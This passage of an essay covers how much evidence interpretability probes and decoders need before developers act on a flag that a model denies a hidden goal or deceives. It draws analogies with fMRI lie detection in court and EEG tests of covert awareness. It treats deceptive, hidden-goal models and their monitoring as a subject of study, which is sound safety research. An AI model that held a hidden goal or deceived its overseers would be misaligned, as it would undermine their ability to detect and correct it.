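Two probes trained on the same examples are far from independent, even if they read different layers, because they learned from the same labels and quirks of style. An oracle and a probe that read the same activations also depend on the same text, so a transcript about fraud could set off both. Testing on new transcripts reduces errors due to chance but doesn't remove shared confounds like this one. Altering the activations to see whether behaviour changes adds a different kind of evidence, although the direction altered often comes from the original decoder.

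The most nearly independent follow-up tests use evidence from outside the activations, such as logs of an agent's actions, its behaviour in situations chosen beforehand, or its training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that, long before writing any Russian, the model had fixed on the idea that the user's real first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples, which an error in the verbalizer couldn't have put in the training data.

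Investigators also search training sets, which are so large that an investigator with a theory will often find some document that fits it. She can guard against this by searching just as hard for documents that would support a rival theory and comparing how many of each she finds.

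## How strong must a positive result be before someone acts on it?

An investigator can't rule out every rival explanation before acting, because checking them takes time. How sure she needs to be depends on what she plans to do. If the positive result is wrong, opening a file on the model does little harm, but telling the public that the model has a hidden goal could do a lot.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

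Let q be the probability that the target state is present, given the flag and everything else the investigator knows. Let A be the cost of acting when the state is absent (a false alarm) and M the cost of not acting when it is present (a miss), each compared with making the right decision. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − q)A, and not acting has an expected cost of qM. Acting is better when qM is larger than (1 − q)A, which means

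q > A / (A + M)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, a flag is worth acting on when it has more than a 1% chance of being correct. The imaginary decoder with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate had a predictive value of about 9% at a base rate of one in 1,000, so about 91 of every 100 flags lead to a wasted review. If a wasted review counts as one unit of harm, reviewing all 100 flags does 91 units of harm, while ignoring them does 9 × 99 = 891. The reviews are therefore worthwhile even though most of them find nothing.

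The same 9% could not support an accusation. Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, punishment requires at least a 10/11, or 91%, probability of guilt. Members of the National Research Council's polygraph committee gave an example in Issues in Science and Technology with 10,000 criminal suspects, in which 83% of those who failed the stricter test were guilty. They thought that failing it would still leave reasonable doubt.

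M should include only the harm that the action would prevent. If reviewers recognise a hidden goal in only half the models that have one, a review prevents about half as much harm, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 2%.

Calculating the probability after a negative result also helps. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the imaginary decoder raises the probability to 8.7% if it flags a case and lowers it to about 0.005% if it doesn't. The decoder can change a decision only if the threshold for acting lies between those two numbers. Someone who assumes that a miss would be catastrophic enough can push the threshold below 0.005%, but the same assumption would justify acting on every unflagged case too, so the flag isn't the reason for acting.

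One could reasonably object that a wrongful accusation violates someone's rights and shouldn't be weighed against other consequences. The formula also leaves out how investigators obtained the evidence and whether the accused could challenge it, both of which matter in court.

### Why the court excluded Semrau's scans

Federal judges in the US decide whether a jury may hear scientific testimony. Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability* lists the factors they consider, which come from the 1993 Supreme Court case *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*: whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether scientists generally accept it.

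In Semrau's case, the trial court counted testing and peer review in his favour, but found that the error rates outside the laboratory were unknown. Judge Stranch, writing for the appeals court, added that Semrau was 63, while the people in Laken's studies were between 18 and 50. None of the studies seemed to have used a third scan to settle a disagreement between the first two. Nobody had presented research on how the brain responds when a person lies about conduct from years earlier and faces prison if he isn't believed.

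The legal blog post *More on Semrau* (2012) agrees with the outcome of the case but not with all of the reasoning. It objects that being testable is no evidence that a theory is true, since we could also test the theory that the Moon will turn into green cheese in 2075. It also argues that laboratory experiments can sometimes be enough. They can show that examiners are able to match fingerprints, because a fingerprint is the same whether someone leaves it in a laboratory or at a crime scene. But brain activity may well change when the stakes are high, and without a theory of how lying affects the brain, nobody can say by how much.

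Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence gave the appeals court a second, independent reason for exclusion. It lets judges exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value. Semrau had risked nothing by taking the test, because nobody would have heard about the scans if he had failed. The test result also covered all his answers together. Prosecutors had charged him with 60 counts of healthcare fraud and 12 of money laundering, and the jury convicted him of three. Stranch pointed out that he could be "not deceptive" overall and still be guilty of a small part of the charges.

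She was particularly troubled by Laken's reason for a third scan. If the test wrongly flags most truthful people, a defendant can always dismiss a bad result and try again. Suppose 35% of truthful people pass, roughly what Laken's testimony implies, and 10% of liars do (an invented figure). Passing a single test multiplies the odds that someone is truthful by 3.5. If defendants can take the test up to five times and stop once they pass, and the errors are independent, 88% of truthful people and 41% of liars will eventually pass. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 2.2.

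Some courts admit polygraph results if both sides agree to this before the test. The agreement stops a defendant from revealing only a favourable result, but it doesn't show that the test is accurate.

### What PCAST asked of forensic experts

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed forensic methods such as matching bullets to guns. It wanted error rates from "black-box" studies, which measure how often examiners correctly judge samples whose origin the researchers know, without needing to explain how the examiners decide. The report, as quoted by the legal scholar David Kaye, gives a false-positive rate for firearms of 1 in 66, with a 95% confidence limit of 1 in 46. PCAST concluded that firearms analysis still fell short of scientific validity, but that courts that allowed it should require experts to report those figures.

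Kaye asks whether a false-positive rate alone conveys the strength of a match. It doesn't, because the strength also depends on the sensitivity and the prior probability. Even if examiners never miss a true match, a false-positive rate of 1 in 66 limits the likelihood ratio to 66. If the bullet was equally likely to have come from any of 1,000 guns, a match to one of them raises the probability that it came from that gun to only about 6%.

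PCAST also proposed that a reliable method should have a false-positive rate below 5%, and perhaps considerably lower. Such a limit is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a positive result is strong evidence. A test that flags 4% of innocent people and 4% of guilty people would meet the limit, yet a positive result would give a jury no evidence of guilt.

Brain-based lie detection would be much harder to test this way, because researchers can fire a known gun but can't easily obtain serious lies that they know are lies. Stranch doubted whether anyone could test the method on real lies, since only Semrau knew whether he was lying.

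### Should courts ask for less than scientists do?

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer thinks courts should set their own standard for evidence, separate from the scientific one. Scientists can wait for better data, but a court has to reach a verdict, and the alternative to weak evidence may be even weaker evidence. Jurors already try to tell whether witnesses are lying by watching them. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen, who are sceptical of fMRI lie detection, report that people identify strangers' lies and truths correctly only about 54% of the time, and that police officers and magistrates do no better. They cite Schauer's argument as a possible route to the use of fMRI lie detection.

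Schauer also stresses that the standard should depend on who is using the evidence. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a defendant only has to raise a doubt. If the other evidence makes guilt 95% probable and conviction requires 91%, a clear scan that multiplies the odds of innocence by 3.5 lowers that probability to 84%. The jury should then acquit, even though a scientist could reasonably refuse to publish a finding based on a test that weak.

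This is a good argument against requiring the same certainty for every purpose, and the cost formula leads to the same conclusion. But the argument works only if the court has some idea of the error rates. Peter Imrey, the government's biostatistician, testified that no usable error rates existed for Semrau's tests, and the 3.5 came partly from an invented number. A jury can give weak evidence a little weight if it knows roughly how weak the evidence is, but nobody could have told this jury whether the right factor was 3.5 or 1.

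The missing error rates are a better reason to exclude brain scans than the more common reply to Schauer, that jurors would trust them too much. The Supreme Court had a similar worry about an "aura of infallibility" around the polygraph. But *Integrating Brain Science and Law* reports that researchers disagree about whether brain evidence has this effect, and that some find little empirical support for it.

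### Looking for awareness in unresponsive patients

Doctors use similar technology for patients in a vegetative state, who open their eyes after a severe brain injury but show no sign of awareness. In 2006 researchers asked a young woman in this state to imagine playing tennis, and her brain activity on fMRI resembled that of healthy people doing the same. In a later study, one patient answered yes-or-no questions about their life by imagining one thing for yes and another for no. Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025) recount both cases in *Consensus on covert awareness*.

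Correct answers are stronger evidence than a response to a command, because the family can check them. Someone with no understanding of the questions would get six in a row right by chance only one time in 64.

EEG is cheaper than fMRI and works at the bedside. In 2011 Damian Cruse and colleagues used it to test 16 patients in a vegetative state. They asked the patients to imagine moving a hand in some blocks of trials and their toes in others, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two from the EEG recordings. They reported that three of the 16 had followed the commands. No other test could confirm this, so the finding depended entirely on the statistical analysis.

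Cruse's group shared its data and software with Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues, whose *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* identified two problems with the original analysis. It treated every trial as independent, but a patient's muscle tension and arousal drift over time, so trials from the same block resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the task. It also tested the classifier only on neighbouring pairs of blocks. When Goldfine and colleagues paired blocks further apart, accuracy fell to chance for one of the three patients and below chance for another.

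For one patient, the classifier was right on about 61% of 202 trials. If the trials are independent, this is 3.2 standard deviations above chance. If they are correlated and carry only as much information as 50 independent trials, it is 1.6 standard deviations above chance, which is unremarkable in a group of 16 patients.

After Goldfine and colleagues allowed for the blocks, one patient still had a p-value below 0.05, but none did after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The reanalysis was a weak test of whether any one patient was aware, however, because the lowest p-value possible with four blocks was 0.0286. If the correction covered all 16 patients, a patient with that value could have passed only if at least nine others had p-values just as low. Goldfine and colleagues accept that their analysis doesn't show that the patients were unaware, and argue only that the original evidence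 was unconvincing.

Evidence published in November 2026 is more favorable to Cruse's method. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, rebuilt ten published tests of command-following and ran them on EEG recordings from patients who had received no command, so every positive result was false. Cruse's 2011 test flagged about 2% of new patients, which is more than the 0.5% expected under its rule but still low. At a 2% rate, the chance of three or more false positives among 16 patients is about 0.4%.

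This doesn't settle the dispute over those three patients. Their recordings contained fluctuating muscle activity, which could have made false positives more likely than in the 2026 study. And where the original publications left a choice open, Gorenshtein and colleagues used the option that gave the fewest positive results.

Three other tests flagged between 14% and 23% of patients. The worst was a spectral test that Goldfine's group had published in 2011, which also wrongly treated related measurements as independent. When Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, its false-positive rate in new patients fell from 22.9% to 0.8%, and it still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients were alternating imagery with rest. But it rarely detected a difference between imagining the left hand and imagining the right, so a positive result may show only that the patient was engaged in some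 task.

Repeating a test can make false positives much more common. One of the three tests flagged 14% of patients after a single run and 63% after up to seven runs. This is close to the 65% that the formula for multiple searches predicts if errors are independent.

### When responsive patients fail the test

The largest study of these tests, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), covers 353 adults at six centres. Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) responded on fMRI or EEG. The share varied from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, partly because the centres used different tasks and analyses.

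Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside, and 43 of them (38%) passed. They suggest that the others failed because the tests demand more memory and sustained attention than a single bedside command does, and because the centres chose strict analyses to avoid false positives.

If we take 38% as the sensitivity, we can use the same correction as for OpenAI's deception monitor to estimate what share of the unresponsive patients can really follow commands. The estimate is 65% with no false positives, 60% with a false-positive rate of 5%, and 12% with the 23% rate of the worst EEG test. These estimates are rough, because covertly aware patients may pass less or more often than responsive ones, and the centres didn't all use the same tests. Even so, the true share could be far above or far below the observed 25%.

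Bodien and colleagues treat false positives as unlikely, because a patient would have to sustain a complex mental task for minutes to produce a positive result. That is a good reason to doubt that an unaware brain would produce the right pattern by accident. It is a weaker reason to doubt that faulty statistics could produce a false positive, since Gorenshtein and colleagues obtained positive results from patients who had no task to perform.

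A negative result is weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands. If the test has a sensitivity of 38% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a negative result lowers a 50% probability of command-following only to 39%. Talking to the patient, explaining procedures and treating possible pain have so little downside that they make sense at 39% too. A doctor who withdrew life support because a patient had failed the test would be relying on a result that most patients who visibly follow commands also get.

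Positive results can also do harm, by giving a family false hope or leading to years of treatment that the patient wouldn't have wanted. Goldfine and colleagues contrast this with devices that let people control a computer with their brain activity, where users can say what they meant and a wrong guess only makes the device work less well. The medical guidelines are suitably cautious. Gorenshtein and colleagues report that European guidelines weakly recommend considering these tests alongside other evidence, and that US guidelines allow them when the bedside examination is ambiguous.

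The name doctors give a positive result can also hide an inference. In a survey by Schnakers and colleagues, experts preferred "covert awareness" to "cognitive motor dissociation", the term Bodien and colleagues use. "Covert awareness" is easier to understand, but a family that hears it may not realise that the test detected a response to a command and that doctors infer awareness from it.

### From a log entry to a public claim

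A developer whose probe flags a model can log the case, investigate it, delay the model's release, or announce that the model has a hidden goal. In odds form, the cost formula gives the likelihood ratio that each action requires:

likelihood ratio needed = (A / M) × (1 − p) / p

where p is the probability of a hidden goal before the flag. The costs in this table are invented, and the last three columns give the ratio needed for three values of p:

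| Action | False alarm : miss | Probability needed | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the case | 1 : 999 | 0.1% | none | none | none |
| Investigate | 1 : 99 | 1% | 10 | none | none |
| Delay the release | 1 : 4 | 20% | 250 | 25 | 2.3 |
| Announce a hidden goal | 19 : 1 | 95% | 19,000 | 1,900 | 170 |

"None" means that the prior probability already reaches the threshold, so the developer could act without running a probe. But a prior of 1% only just reaches the threshold for an investigation, so a negative probe result would make an investigation unjustified.

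Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had a ratio of about 31. Taken at face value, that would justify a delay, but not an announcement, by a developer with a prior of 1%. But the ratio comes from only two models, and these actions concern a whole model. By the 3/n rule, a perfectly sensitive probe would have to be tested on about 75 independently trained honest models without a false alarm to show a ratio of at least 25. To show a ratio of 1,900, it would need about 5,700 such models, far more than anyone is likely to have. A public claim about a hidden goal must therefore rest mainly on other evidence, such as the model's behaviour or its training data.

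A developer can still report the probe's result: "Our probe flagged this model, and the probe also flags about 3% of honest denials." This statement can be true even if the model has no hidden goal, because it is a claim about the test.

The harm from acting on a false positive also depends on the details of the action. Delaying a release by a week to run more tests is much less disruptive than cancelling it, so it needs less evidence. A false alarm does more harm when reviewers are busy, because it takes time away from a case that might be real. If a probe flags 0.1% of ten million conversations, a team that can read only 100 of the 10,000 flagged cases should start with the highest scores. Some actions do so little harm when mistaken that they can be automated. For example, the misuse probe for Claude can trigger a refusal without human review, since someone with a harmless request can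 usually rephrase it.

Anthropic's researchers used a decoder's descriptions to start an investigation that led them to the faulty training examples behind Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. When descriptions mentioned deception, the researchers didn't treat them as proof that the model had planned to deceive.

Developers need to qualify reassuring results too, as OpenAI did when it published Apollo's caveat about Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in tests. A negative result from a probe needs a similar warning if nobody has measured how often the probe misses a hidden goal.

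### What a report should state

Medicine already has a standard for reporting the accuracy of diagnostic tests. STARD, last revised in 2015, is a checklist of 30 items, and Gorenshtein and colleagues followed it. Researchers who use it should report, among other things, the test's intended use, whether they chose the threshold in advance, how they established who really had the condition, and the test's accuracy with confidence intervals.

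STARD covers studies of a test. A report on one flagged person or model needs some further items, including the number of searches and the range of plausible base rates. This example describes an invented investigation of a single model:

| Item | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Target | The model denies having a goal that it has. The probe doesn't show what the goal is. |
| Unit | One verdict for the whole model, from its average score on 200 fixed questions |
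| Threshold | 0.80, chosen before the test. This model scored 0.86. |
| Sensitivity | 18 of 20 models with a hidden goal flagged: 90% (95% interval 68% to 99%) |
| False-positive rate | 2 of 100 honest models flagged: 2% (95% interval 0.2% to 7%) |
| Labels | Researchers trained the goals into the 20 models and checked them on tasks left out of the training. |
| Searches | Twelve layers compared on other models, one layer used here, no repeat tests and no other decoders |
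| Base rate | 0.1% to 10%, which gives a probability of 4% to 83% after the flag |
| Intended use | Deciding whether to investigate |

The unit matters because 20,000 answers from 100 honest models are still a sample of only 100 models. The report should give the score as well as the verdict, since a score just above the threshold is weaker evidence than the average score among flagged models. The labels show that the probe has been tested only on goals that researchers installed, so its sensitivity to a goal that arose by accident is unknown.

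Listing the searches would have been especially useful in Semrau's case, where a favourable scan followed an unfavourable one on the same subject. The words "no other decoders" matter for the same reason. A developer that ran ten decoders and reported one would leave out most of the evidence.

The likelihood ratio in this example is 45 at the measured rates, but about 10 if the sensitivity is at the bottom of its interval and the false-positive rate is at the top of its interval. With the lower ratio and the lowest base rate, the probability of a hidden goal is about 1%, which is roughly the threshold for an investigation based on the earlier table. With the measured rates and the highest base rate, the probability is 83%, which is enough to justify delaying a release but not announcing that the model has a hidden goal.
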